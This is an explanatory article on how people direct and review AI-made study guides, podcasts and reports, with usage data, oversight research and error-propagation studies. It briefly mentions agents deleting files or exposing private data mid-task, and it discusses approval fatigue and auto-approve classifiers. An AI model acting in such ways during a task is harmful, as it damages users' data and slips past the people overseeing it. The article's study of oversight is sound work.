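# Human oversight of AI-generated guides, podcasts and reports when the human is largely out of the loop

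## What it means for the human to be largely out of the loop

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the work people do to direct, watch, check and correct AI systems. Much of the writing about it concerns systems that make or recommend a decision, such as a credit score or a medical diagnosis. People now also ask AI systems for work products, meaning finished items meant for use or publication, such as study guides, podcast episodes and reports. The person who requests one can receive it without having written or read any of it. The human is largely out of the loop when that person sets the task and receives the result, but follows little of the work in between and checks little of the result.

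Ipsos (2026) found in a poll of American schoolteachers that 62% had used AI for their work. Of those, 69% had used it to create study guides, quizzes or classroom materials, which is roughly four in ten of all the teachers polled. In a hypothetical case, a biology teacher types two sentences on a Sunday evening: "Make a ten-page study guide on cellular respiration for my ninth-grade class. Include a glossary and practice questions." The guide is ready a few minutes later. The teacher scrolls through it, likes the diagrams, fixes a heading and hands it out on Monday. Page seven lists glycolysis, the first stage in the breakdown of sugar, among the steps that take place inside the mitochondria, but it takes place outside them, in the cytoplasm. The answer key has the same mistake, so checking the guide against it would not reveal the error. This is a silent defect, an error with no visible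 sign that is found only by deliberate examination.

### Direction and review

Direction is what the user tells the system before and during the work about the goal, audience, sources and format, along with any corrections. In two sentences, the teacher gave a topic, a length, a class and two components, but left out the textbook and the content of the coming test. Review means that a person examines the substance of the product before anyone uses or publishes it. Fixing a heading is therefore not review, and scrolling through ten pages barely counts.

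Directing an AI and reviewing its output are separate kinds of work, and developers who use AI agents treat them that way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers who use agents, which are AI programs that plan and carry out tasks with many steps on their own. The developers directed the agent by setting limits and standing instructions in advance and by planning the task with it. They also occasionally watched it run, and they reviewed what it produced. Several put effort into planning so that they would have less to review and repair later. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, so the interviews are better evidence for the kinds of oversight that exist than for how common each one is.

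Good direction can reduce the number of errors in a product, but someone still has to check the product to find the ones that remain. If the biology teacher had attached the textbook chapter, the AI might well have put glycolysis in the right place, but the teacher would still have had to read page seven to know whether it had.

Approving an agent's steps is easily mistaken for reviewing its work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) follows one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, through five levels of user involvement. At the level where the user is an "approver", the agent asks for passwords when it meets a login screen and for an access key when it needs an analysis tool. Before it compiles the report, it asks whether a casual, bullet-pointed document will do. A user could answer all these questions carefully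 without judging any of the report's claims about the economy.

Many users will not answer an agent's prompts carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face one prompt after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Many agents also have an auto-approve setting, which lets them act without asking the user to confirm each step. Turning it on has limited effect on the eventual reader of a report, because the confirmations were never a check on the text. They guard against harms that Mitchell and colleagues point out, such as an agent deleting files or making private data public while it works. Reading the finished report would not undo those harms.

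### Degrees of involvement

The same study guide could be produced in at least four ways. The last column of the table roughly matches each one to the nearest of the five user roles that Feng and colleagues distinguish.

| Degree of involvement | What the teacher does | When review happens | Nearest role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing with AI help | Writes the guide, asking the system for a definition or a practice question | In the course of writing | Operator |
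| Steering through drafts | Requests a draft, sends corrections, requests another | Draft by draft, on whatever the corrections concern | Collaborator or consultant |
| Checking only the end result | Sends one request and looks at what comes back | Once, anywhere from a skim to a line-by-line reading | Approver or observer |
| Publishing unseen | Sets things up so that the guide goes straight to the class web page | Never | Observer |

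Those roles fit only loosely because they describe what the user does while the agent works. In this scheme, an observer has an activity log and an emergency off-switch, and otherwise waits for the report. The scheme doesn't cover what observers do with the finished report, which they might read line by line or forward unread.

Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, deals with this by scoring a text on several scales. One scale covers who controlled the process, from C0 (fully human-controlled) to C4 (a largely autonomous pipeline). Another covers how the text was evaluated, with levels E0 (accepted with no review), E1 (automated checks only), E2 (partial human review), E3 (full human review) and E4 (independent or multi-stage validation). The biology guide would be about C3, where the AI produces most of the content and a human approves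 it, and at best E2. Xexéo offers the scales as a vocabulary for disclosure and tries them out only on the article itself. He also concedes that authors may not be able to tell neighbouring levels apart. Separate scales are still useful, because a label such as "AI-generated" covers both a guide that three biologists have checked and one that nobody has read.

"Largely out of the loop" begins partway down the third row of the table, where a person both follows little of the production and checks little of the result. A teacher who requests a guide in two sentences and then skims it is largely out of the loop. A teacher who makes the same request but spends the evening comparing the guide with the textbook is not, even though she was absent from its production. Neither framework sets a minimum number of minutes or share of pages for staying in the loop, and any such minimum would have to depend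 on the product.

In a borderline case, the teacher steers the guide through six drafts but corrects only layout, tone and length. This teacher has followed the work closely and is in the loop by any ordinary standard, yet all six drafts wrongly place glycolysis in the mitochondria. At the other extreme, the system publishes text that no one has seen. Editorial responsibility, the ultimate legal responsibility of a named person or body for publishing a text, can then fall on someone who has never read it.

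It is hard to establish whether the degree of human involvement matters to the people who receive the product. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) reports on a randomised trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a private school chain in Turkey. Teachers who received an AI assistant used it mainly to generate lecture notes, assignments and exams. Average achievement did not change, but it fell among students of teachers whose classes had lower marks to begin with. Alp Sungu, the study's lead author, suspects that stronger teachers treated the output as a first draft and revised it, while weaker ones used it unchanged. The researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials, so the trial measured the effect of access to the tool but could not confirm whether closer review explains the difference.

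### Complacency and bias

Research on automation uses two terms for how people who are nominally in charge let errors through. Automation complacency is monitoring a usually reliable system less often or less closely than the task requires, so that errors go unnoticed. Automation bias is following a machine's output instead of looking for evidence or using one's own judgement. A person may look directly at an error and still accept it because the machine produced it.

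After a dozen good study guides, a complacent teacher no longer reads page seven of the next one. A teacher with automation bias reads the page and faintly remembers that glycolysis belongs in the cytoplasm, but trusts the guide without checking the textbook. Getting the complacent teacher to read the page might be enough, but the teacher with automation bias has already read it and needs a source other than the guide, along with a reason to consult it.

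Researchers draw the line between automation bias and complacency in different places. Suppose the guide leaves out fermentation, which is on the test, and the teacher does not notice. The standard definition of automation bias, by Mosier and colleagues, includes the phrase "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing"; *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes it in a discussion of hiring software. The definition covers errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, so the teacher's oversight would count as automation bias. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) instead ties the bias to incorrect advice and treats a failure when advice is missing as a sign of complacency. An earlier review, *Complacency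 and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. It found them in both novices and experts.

Neither term applies to every light check. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions of complacency generally require that a person monitors less than some norm demands and that performance suffers as a result. A teacher who only glances at an AI-written seating plan has probably checked it enough. The norm for a ten-page guide is less obvious, and teachers mostly have to set it themselves.

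### Feeling careful and catching the error

If someone asked the biology teacher on Monday whether the guide had been checked, the truthful answer would be yes. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment on people supervising a coding agent, separates three things that this answer combines.

Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people believe they have evaluated the work. The experiment measured it by asking people to rate their confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what people observably do to get evidence beyond the system's first output, such as inspecting that output, going back to the requirements or running their own test. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the errors present, which the experiment measured by whether the person repaired the planted defect. A residual error is one that remains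 in the product after review.

The teacher can score well on the first two and fail the third. Suppose the teacher rereads the introduction, tries two practice questions against the answer key and asks the system to check the guide for mistakes. After all this activity, most people would feel they had been thorough. But the answer key contains the same error, and the system's check of its own work is not independent evidence. The only useful check would have been comparing page seven with the textbook.

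Counting actions is therefore a poor way to measure oversight. In interviews before the experiment, one participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that a long exchange with an AI could be mindless if the person only replied "yes" or "no" or asked it to fix whatever had not worked. Counting can also miss oversight, since a person who takes no action for ten minutes may be reading.

A rival definition of effective oversight is based on what the overseer needs to have instead of what gets fixed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) relays an argument that an overseer is effective if and only if four requirements hold: causal power (the person can change the outcome), epistemic access (they can understand what is going on), self-control (they can act on their own decisions) and fitting intentions (they want to prevent harm). The biology teacher can rewrite or discard the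 guide, knows the subject and wants the class to learn, but their self-control late on a Sunday is more doubtful. The list is useful to anyone designing a tool or a job because it identifies what to provide. Its weakness is that a teacher could meet all four requirements and still miss the problem with glycolysis.

Defining oversight by results avoids that problem, but the results are hard to measure outside experiments. Experimenters know which errors they planted, whereas a teacher who skims an ordinary guide and finds no errors can't tell whether it has five or none.

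### Why a guide is harder to check than a prediction

The usual vocabulary of oversight comes from simpler products. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the models it compares all assume a classifier, a system that sorts cases into categories, with a human who receives its output. The overseer of a classifier has one item to accept or reject. Mitchell and colleagues contrast this with generative systems, whose users must evaluate long text or code that often has no single correct answer.

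A long guide is likely to contain errors even if each statement in it is very likely to be right. Suppose a guide contains 200 statements that a teacher could check, and each has a 99% chance of being right. The guide will contain two errors on average, and if errors occur independently, the chance that it contains none is 0.99^200, or about 13%. At half a minute per statement, checking them all would take an hour and forty minutes.

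When a task has no single right answer, the output can be faulty without containing a false statement. A guide can be accurate throughout and still give two pages to a side topic and a paragraph to the main one. Other faults show only when several outputs are compared. *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025) describes tests by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of media. Testers asked AI teaching assistants for plans to manage a disruptive student and changed only the student's name. Across many trials, the suggestions differed with the race and gender that the names implied. "Annie" tended to get strategies for calming the situation, while "Lakeesha" tended to get "immediate" responses. A teacher who reads one plan for one student, however carefully, cannot detect this pattern without other plans to compare it with.

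Checking also depends on whether there is anything to notice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer searches for cues of a problem and succeeds only if those cues are accessible, observable and timely, and the person can pick them out. Failed software often produces an error message, but a wrong sentence in a guide produces no such cue. Errors in a podcast are even harder to notice, because the listener cannot scan ahead or see a source, and a doubtful claim is gone in a few seconds. References in reports ought to help, but a citation to a work that does not exist has the same form as a real one until someone looks it up. Xexéo writes that references from one leading 2026 model are almost all correct. That removes much of the older problem, though a genuine reference may still fail to support the sentence it accompanies.

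Readers have long taken clean prose and tidy layout as signs that a text was written with care. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users mistook fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, for accuracy. As Xexéo writes, "a polished text is not necessarily a reviewed text". A colleague's rough draft often has gaps and question marks where its author was unsure, and a reviewer can start there. The study guide reads smoothly throughout, so its prose doesn't show a reviewer where to start.

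## How much direction and review users give

Evidence on how closely people direct and check AI work comes from usage logs and surveys. AI companies log what users type and which settings they choose. These logs are better than surveys for studying direction, because a user who wants a glossary has to ask for one. But they are a poor record of review, since users can check the work outside the system, for example by comparing a page with a textbook. Researchers can ask about such checks in surveys, but the answers depend on people remembering and admitting how little they checked.

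### Directing more, checking less

*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026), published in February by the company that makes the AI system Claude, analysed 9,830 conversations from 20 to 26 January 2026 on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Anthropic started with 24 behaviours that it regards as signs of skilled use and kept the 11 that can be seen in a chat log. A Claude model then recorded whether each behaviour occurred at least once in each conversation.

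In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool. These 1,209 conversations are the closest thing in the data to requests for a work product. The table shows the share of conversations with each behaviour. Anthropic published the comparison for seven of the 11 behaviours. Two of the differences appear to be off by 0.1 percentage points because of rounding.

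| Behaviour | All conversations | With an artifact | Without an artifact | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refines the work over several exchanges | 85.7% | 94.1% | 84.5% | +9.7 |
| Clarifies the goal | 51.1% | 64.0% | 49.3% | +14.7 |
| Gives examples of a good result | 41.1% | 52.9% | 39.5% | +13.4 |
| Specifies format and structure | 30.0% | 42.8% | 28.3% | +14.5 |
| Says how the AI should interact | 30.0% | – | – | – |
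| Describes tone and style | 22.7% | – | – | – |
| Notices that context may be missing | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% | −5.2 |
| Defines the audience | 17.6% | – | – | – |
| Questions the AI's reasoning | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% | −3.1 |
| Discusses the approach first | 10.1% | – | – | – |
| Checks facts | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% | −3.7 |

People who were having something made gave more direction than other users, but did less of all three behaviors that resemble review. These drops are unlikely to be due to chance, since even the smallest is about three times its standard error, assuming the conversations are independent.

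ThePrint's *Only 3.1% of AI users question the codes, documents produced by AI* (2026) misreads two differences in the last column as rates, the 3.1 points for questioning the reasoning and the 5.2 points for noticing missing context. Users questioned the reasoning in 13% of the conversations with artifacts, about four times the reported figure, and noticed missing context in 15.8%. Both percentages are shares of conversations, not users, and one person may have had several conversations.

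The absolute differences were small, but fact-checking was 40% less common in conversations with artifacts, and questioning the reasoning was about a fifth less common. The low rate of fact-checking matters at least as much as the drop, since users visibly checked facts in only about 1 in 20 conversations that produced an artifact.

### Other explanations for the gap

The index's data are correlational, so they don't show that polished output causes users to review it less. The Decoder, an AI news site, made that causal claim in the headline of its article about the index. Anthropic offers it only as one possibility, since users may treat work that looks finished as finished, and there are at least two other explanations.

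Users may check artifacts outside the chat by running the code, trying out the app or showing the draft to a colleague. These checks require something to run or show, so chat logs probably omit more review in conversations with artifacts than in ordinary ones. Users may also compare a claim with what they already know without typing anything.

The other possible explanation is that the tasks differ. Someone designing a user interface has fewer facts to check than someone asking about a medicine. Anthropic's comparison groups documents with apps and code and includes no separate rates for documents. People might check reports as often as ordinary answers but check apps and code less, which would lower the average.

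Users who refined the work over several exchanges questioned the reasoning in 17.9% of conversations, against 3.2% for those who did not. Part of that difference arises because a longer conversation has more room for any behaviour to occur. This pattern makes the gap harder to dismiss, because conversations with artifacts involved more refining. On that basis alone, users should have questioned the reasoning slightly more often in them, but they did so less often. The extra exchanges may have gone into layout and tone, as with the teacher who corrects six drafts without checking what they say about glycolysis.

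The sample also leaves out the people who are furthest out of the loop, because Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges. A teacher who types two sentences, downloads the guide and leaves would not appear in it. The 85.7% who refined their work are therefore a share of the people who had several exchanges, and the share among all requests must be lower. Anthropic adds that its users in that week were probably early adopters who were comfortable with AI, though the results were consistent across days of the week and six languages.

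The 5.5% is best taken as a rough minimum for how often users check facts in longer conversations that produce an artifact. The index has no figure for one-line requests.

### Delegation and collaboration

Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, divides conversations by how much the user takes part. "Automation" covers directive conversations, in which the user simply hands over a task, and feedback loops, in which the user sends the result back with corrections. "Augmentation" covers more collaborative conversations, in which the AI complements the user's abilities.

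Anthropic reported in September 2025 that directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% of the total, but later editions of its report do not show a steady move towards delegation in chat. Augmentation made up 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*. The newest edition, from June, does not update the overall split.

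The split is a weak measure of how closely users oversee the work. A user who sends an email back five times for changes counts as automating, and so does one who hands over a translation and then checks it line by line.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) is more useful here because it sorts conversations by what they produce. Documents and reports were the main output in 15% of conversations in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. Among work conversations the share was 20%. (This report calls any main output an artifact, even an explanation, and so finds one in 93% of conversations. That figure is not comparable with the 12.3% in the AI Fluency Index.)

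It found that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article in chat and Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that did so in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which people also use for writing, had a single human prompt. The requests were similar. Across all outputs, Anthropic's classifier rated the AI's autonomy 0.37 points higher in Claude Code on a five-point scale, and about two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks. The gap remained when both products ran the same model, so the product seems to affect how much direction people give.

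But a single prompt may carry more direction than it appears to. OpenAI's agent, Codex, can follow saved instructions called skills. Antoine Buteau's *Agentic AI turns work into delegation* summarises OpenAI data in which the share of Codex tasks that used a skill rose from 5.4% in March 2026 to 26.6% in June. Someone who types "write this week's post" may already have spent a day writing a skill that sets out the audience, sources and house style. Prompt counts also don't show whether that person read the post.

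OpenAI's other figures also suggest that users are delegating more, but how much more depends on the measure. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI and three universities that measured output in tokens, the small units of text that models process. Codex produced 63% of the output tokens for outside organisations and 16.5% for individual users. Only around 17% of active users at those organisations used Codex, but agents produce far more text per request than a chat does, so a minority of users can account for most of the output. SmarterX's summary of the same research adds that the share of individual users who gave Codex a task equivalent to more than eight hours of skilled human work had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year.

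For ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI separates "asking" for information from "doing", in which the user wants an output or a completed task. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* found that people are more than twice as likely to use it for doing at work as outside work. OpenAI notes that the dataset excludes Codex and enterprise accounts, so it probably underrepresents business use. The dataset also records only what people request, so it doesn't show whether anyone reads the reports they ask for.

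### Letting the agent run

Logs from coding agents give more direct evidence of oversight because they record when a person steps in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the agent asks before each action, but users can turn on auto-approve. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

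More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. In the study, a turn lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

The two trends are compatible because interrupting partly replaces approving. A user who approves every step can refuse a bad one before it runs, and so seldom needs to interrupt. With auto-approve on, interrupting is the main way to stop a mistake in progress.

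Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That may be right, but the change of method would account for some of the rise even if nobody watched more closely, and Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input. Users also interrupted for mixed reasons. In 32% of interruptions they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

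The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Experienced users with such heavy use may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

Most turns in the study were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The growth was in the longest turns, where the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

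Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, and as tasks became more complex it did this more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments. Such questions would not have prevented the error in the biology guide, because the agent placed glycolysis in the mitochondria without any sign of doubt and so had no reason to ask about it.

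Anthropic also looked at tool calls (single actions, such as editing a file) made by agents that its customers had built on Claude, and found less human involvement in harder tasks. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because the classifier sometimes detected a human where there was none.

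None of this transfers easily to documents. Anthropic points out that people can test software, compare versions and review it before release, whereas in some other fields checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it. A programmer who approves nothing along the way can still run tests at the end, but the teacher has no such test for a study guide, and watching it being written would not make hidden defects easier to see.

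Approval rates also don't show how carefully users review requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests. Inattentive users would be expected to produce a rate like that, but so would attentive users of an agent that mostly asks to do sensible things. Anthropic has since given Claude Code an "auto mode", in which a classifier takes over much of the approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the classifier screens each action for destructive effects such as mass deletion of files. Writing a false sentence in a report has no such effect, so the classifier would allow it.

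### More output than anyone can read

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Writing and data analysis grew from about 10% of sessions to 20% over that period, making the logs more relevant to documents. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. For a study guide, the latter would determine most of the content.

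Each prompt produced an average of 2,400 words of output, including code. Reading that much at 240 words a minute takes ten minutes, not counting time spent checking it. Output also rose with the user's skill in the subject, so the people best able to review it had the most to read. Prompts from novices typically produced around 600 words and those from experts 3,200.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimated that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents write. Much of that text is presumably intermediate work that nobody needs to see, but the volume makes line-by-line reading impractical as a general policy at the company.

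Supervision has become a larger part of the job. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same study that setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, says this fits a long-standing idea in safety research that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. Hochstein also observes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't, little is lost when an agent waits for someone to read its last report.

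### What workers say about checking

Surveys of whether people check AI output give very different results. *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* (Cawley, 2026) reports that 24% of 2,000 British workers said they verify AI answers before going ahead, and some 39% had acted on an answer that turned out wrong or unsuitable. *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work* (Cawley, 2026) reports on a different survey, of 8,316 people who use AI at work, in which 34% said they forward AI-generated work without checking it.

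Taken at face value, the second survey implies that up to two thirds of users check, nearly three times the share in the first. The surveys sampled different people, but the difference in wording may matter more. Someone who looks over a report before emailing it has checked it in some sense, but would be exaggerating if they said they had verified it.

ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports on a survey of British business leaders by the research company GWI, in which 29% said they verify AI output "most of the time" and 31% only occasionally. Another 36% cross-check it with a different AI tool. This is better than checking it with the same tool, but two models trained on similar material can make the same mistake. Fifty-six percent of the leaders had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading.

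All of these surveys have commercial sponsors. O'Reilly, which commissioned the first, is a learning company, and the second comes from Use.AI, an AI vendor. GWI sells survey data, and its founder advises companies to ground their decisions in evidence from "real people". Sponsors like these have some interest in alarming results, but respondents also have a reason to appear careful, and it is hard to say which affects the results more.

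In an older survey, from August 2025, 132 Anthropic engineers said they could fully hand over up to 20% of their tasks to AI, mostly tedious ones, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. These were expert users at an AI company, yet they still kept some part in the rest of their tasks. Agents have improved so much since then that the number is now mainly of historical interest.

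Even the lowest survey figure for checking, 24%, is more than four times the 5.5% of artifact conversations in which Anthropic's logs showed a fact check. The two figures are compatible because the survey counts people while the logs count conversations, and a worker who checks one document in ten can honestly claim to check. Some checking also happens outside the logged conversations. In the Use.AI survey, 58% of workers had no rules for checking AI work, so they had to decide for themselves whether a quick skim counts.

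## How the system fills in what the user left out, and what it reports back

A short instruction leaves most decisions about a product to the system. In a hypothetical case, a member of a parents' association uploads six papers on later school start times and types, "Make a podcast episode from these six papers." The member has chosen the format and the sources, but hasn't specified the audience, the length, the question to answer or what to do where the papers disagree. Four of the papers find that teenagers sleep longer when school starts later, and the fifth finds that the gain fades within a year. The sixth is an old scan, and the tool fails to extract any text from it.

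Most podcast tools work in two stages. According to *PodBench* (2026), a language model writes a script and speech software then voices it, because audio models still have trouble producing long stretches of speech directly. The script therefore contains every claim in the episode before any audio exists. *AI-generated podcasts* (2025) describes how tools such as Google's NotebookLM retrieve passages from the user's files and give them to a general-purpose language model, which writes the script.

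An agent that writes research reports also has to find its sources. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the process to three actions: searching the web, fetching a page and stopping. A search returns titles, addresses and short snippets, and the agent picks which pages to open in full. Once it stops, it writes the report from the pages it has collected. A good report has to be supported by those pages, reconcile the ones that conflict and cover the whole request. An episode that dropped the fifth paper could be supported by its sources but leave conflicts between them unresolved and part of the request uncovered.

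The table follows the parent's request through six steps.

| Step | Decision the user did not make | Typical error | Does the episode show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the request | Who will listen, and what they want to know | A chatty introduction for families, when the parent wanted evidence for the school board | Yes, to the parent; other listeners cannot tell |
| Choosing sources | How much weight each paper gets | The fifth paper gets one sentence or none | No |
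| Extracting claims | Which findings and qualifications to keep | "Is associated with" becomes "causes" | Only to someone who compares it with the paper |
| Drafting | How to join the findings into a story | The script adds a claim that is in none of the papers | Rarely, because the addition sounds like the rest |
| Adding dialogue (in a report, citations) | Who says what, and how firmly | The host's question takes a disputed finding for granted (in a report, a source does not support its sentence) | No (in a report, only to a reader who opens the source) |
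| Voicing (in a report, formatting) | Voices, pace and emphasis | A mispronounced name, or a tentative result in a confident voice | The name, yes; the misplaced confidence, no |

### Errors on the way from the papers to the script

How a system interprets a request affects which evidence it selects as well as its tone. If a tool assumes the listeners are worried parents, it may pick out passages on health and leave out those on bus timetables. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) studies this in agents that write comparisons, by changing the user's stated priority and comparing the searches the agents run, the sources they retrieve and the sources they cite. Someone who reads only the report sees the cited sources but cannot tell which searches the agent never ran.

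The same paper cites a finding from DeepHalluBench, a test of research agents, that the agents favoured evidence they encountered early or repeatedly. A podcast tool with a similar bias would favour the four papers that agree over the fifth, because the four repeat one another. The bias may be weaker when the tool has only a few files and no search results to rank.

Report systems often split the later steps among several agents. In Nvidia's AI-Q and in MS-Agent, which led a ranking of open-source report systems in May 2026, searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone, because the content and citations can change each time one agent passes material to the next. They ran three such systems on 20 requests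 and sampled up to 200 sentences from each kind of agent. They checked each sentence against the material the agent had received to find where errors began.

Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. In AI-Q, the step that summarised all the documents found for a query had mistakes in 62% of sentences, and the researchers' notes in the three systems had mistakes in 47% to 71%. Combining several sources seems to be much harder than summarising one, and making a six-paper episode mostly involves combining sources.

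Those rates overstate how much was false. Hirsch and colleagues counted a sentence as a mistake if the agent's material did not support it, but also if it relied on uncited material, had no citation or lacked some of the citations it needed. Even an unsupported sentence may be true. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, and about 31% of those were unsupported statements, or roughly a quarter of all errors in the reports.

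The study is small, and an AI judge did the sorting. On 50 sentences that people also labelled, the judge chose the same category 76% of the time. The systems also ran on models that are now old or were small to begin with. MS-Agent's orchestrator, which used GPT-5, made mistakes in 17% of sentences, while TrajectoryKit's, which used a small open model, made them in 92.5%. The two systems differ in design as well, but a gap that large suggests that the strength of the model matters a great deal, and systems built on the latest models should do better. The explanation based on lost detail got some support from a further test. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator excerpts from the sources in place of the researchers' notes, and told it to avoid uncited information, citation recall rose by 5%. (Citation recall is the share of claims that the cited sources support.)

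Podcast scripts have a further source of error because they have to hold a listener's attention as well as inform. In *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy, 2026), several language models wrote scripts from 1,500 documents in five fields, including medicine and law. In each script, a host asked questions and an expert answered them. A judge model scored every turn from 1 to 5 for how well the document supported it, and the episode's score was the average. GPT-4o scored highest, averaging 3.89.

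That average could mean that almost every turn in a script strays slightly from the document, or that 72% of turns have full support and 28% have none (0.72 × 5 + 0.28 × 1 = 3.88). GPT-4o scored all the scripts, including its own. The models that wrote the scripts all date from 2024, so the figure is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is in today's tools.

A statement can also be true without being faithful to the source document. Dutta and colleagues describe an episode that NotebookLM made from *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. The hosts mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy, which was true but could not have come from the paper, because ChatGPT did not exist in 2017. Many listeners would welcome that addition. In the episode on school start times, though, a possibly inaccurate claim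 about teenage body clocks from the model's training could enter the script in the same way, and listeners would assume that it came from the papers.

Dutta and colleagues scored coverage of the document separately. This matters for the fifth paper because a script could get a 5 on every turn without mentioning that the extra sleep fades. Omissions are arguably the worst kind of error for a listener, because a missing finding, unlike a strange claim, gives them no reason to be suspicious.

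Dialogue can also carry an error from one turn to the next. PodAgent, a research system in *PodEval* (2025), divides the scriptwriting among a host, a guest and a writer. If the host asks, "So why does the extra sleep last?", a guest who answers has already accepted that it does last, which the fifth paper disputes. Dutta and colleagues built their repair tool to prevent such errors from spreading. It rewrites an unsupported turn before the model writes the next one.

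Researchers have measured the citations in reports more closely than the dialogue in podcasts. DeepResearch Bench, a widely used test, scores a report's quality separately from the accuracy of its citations, so bad references show up even when the report is well argued. But *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, to the passage in the source, to the source's reliability. A sentence could pass a citation check because a blog post supports it, even if the blog post is wrong.

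The last step mostly adds polish. A year after its launch in 2024, NotebookLM's podcast feature offered four styles of episode. Some competing services also let the user edit a transcript before they produce the audio, according to *AI-generated podcasts*. That is by far the easiest time for a parent to check the script, because text is quicker to scan than speech and a correction requires no new recording. Written products are improving too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the company's newest model produces documents that "read less like AI" and contain less filler. This makes the documents better, but it also removes stock phrases that might have prompted a reviewer to look harder.

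### Right once and right throughout

Current models answer most single questions correctly, and a user who has seen many good answers may expect a long product to be just as good. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows why single answers and long products differ. The benchmark, which Google published in November, has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question several times.

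The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had several tries and any success counted, all five reached 100%, so they could solve every family. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gap between what a model could do and what it did every time was 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model and 80.1 for the least consistent.

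An episode needs consistency because every claim in it has to be right, and small error rates add up over its length, as they did in the study guide with 200 statements. If a script makes 60 factual statements, each with an independent 97% chance of being correct, the chance that the script has no errors is about 16%. For a 90% chance of no errors, each statement would need to be right about 99.8% of the time (0.9^(1/60)). A model can therefore improve a lot on single questions, from 97% to 99%, and still make an error in almost half of its episodes.

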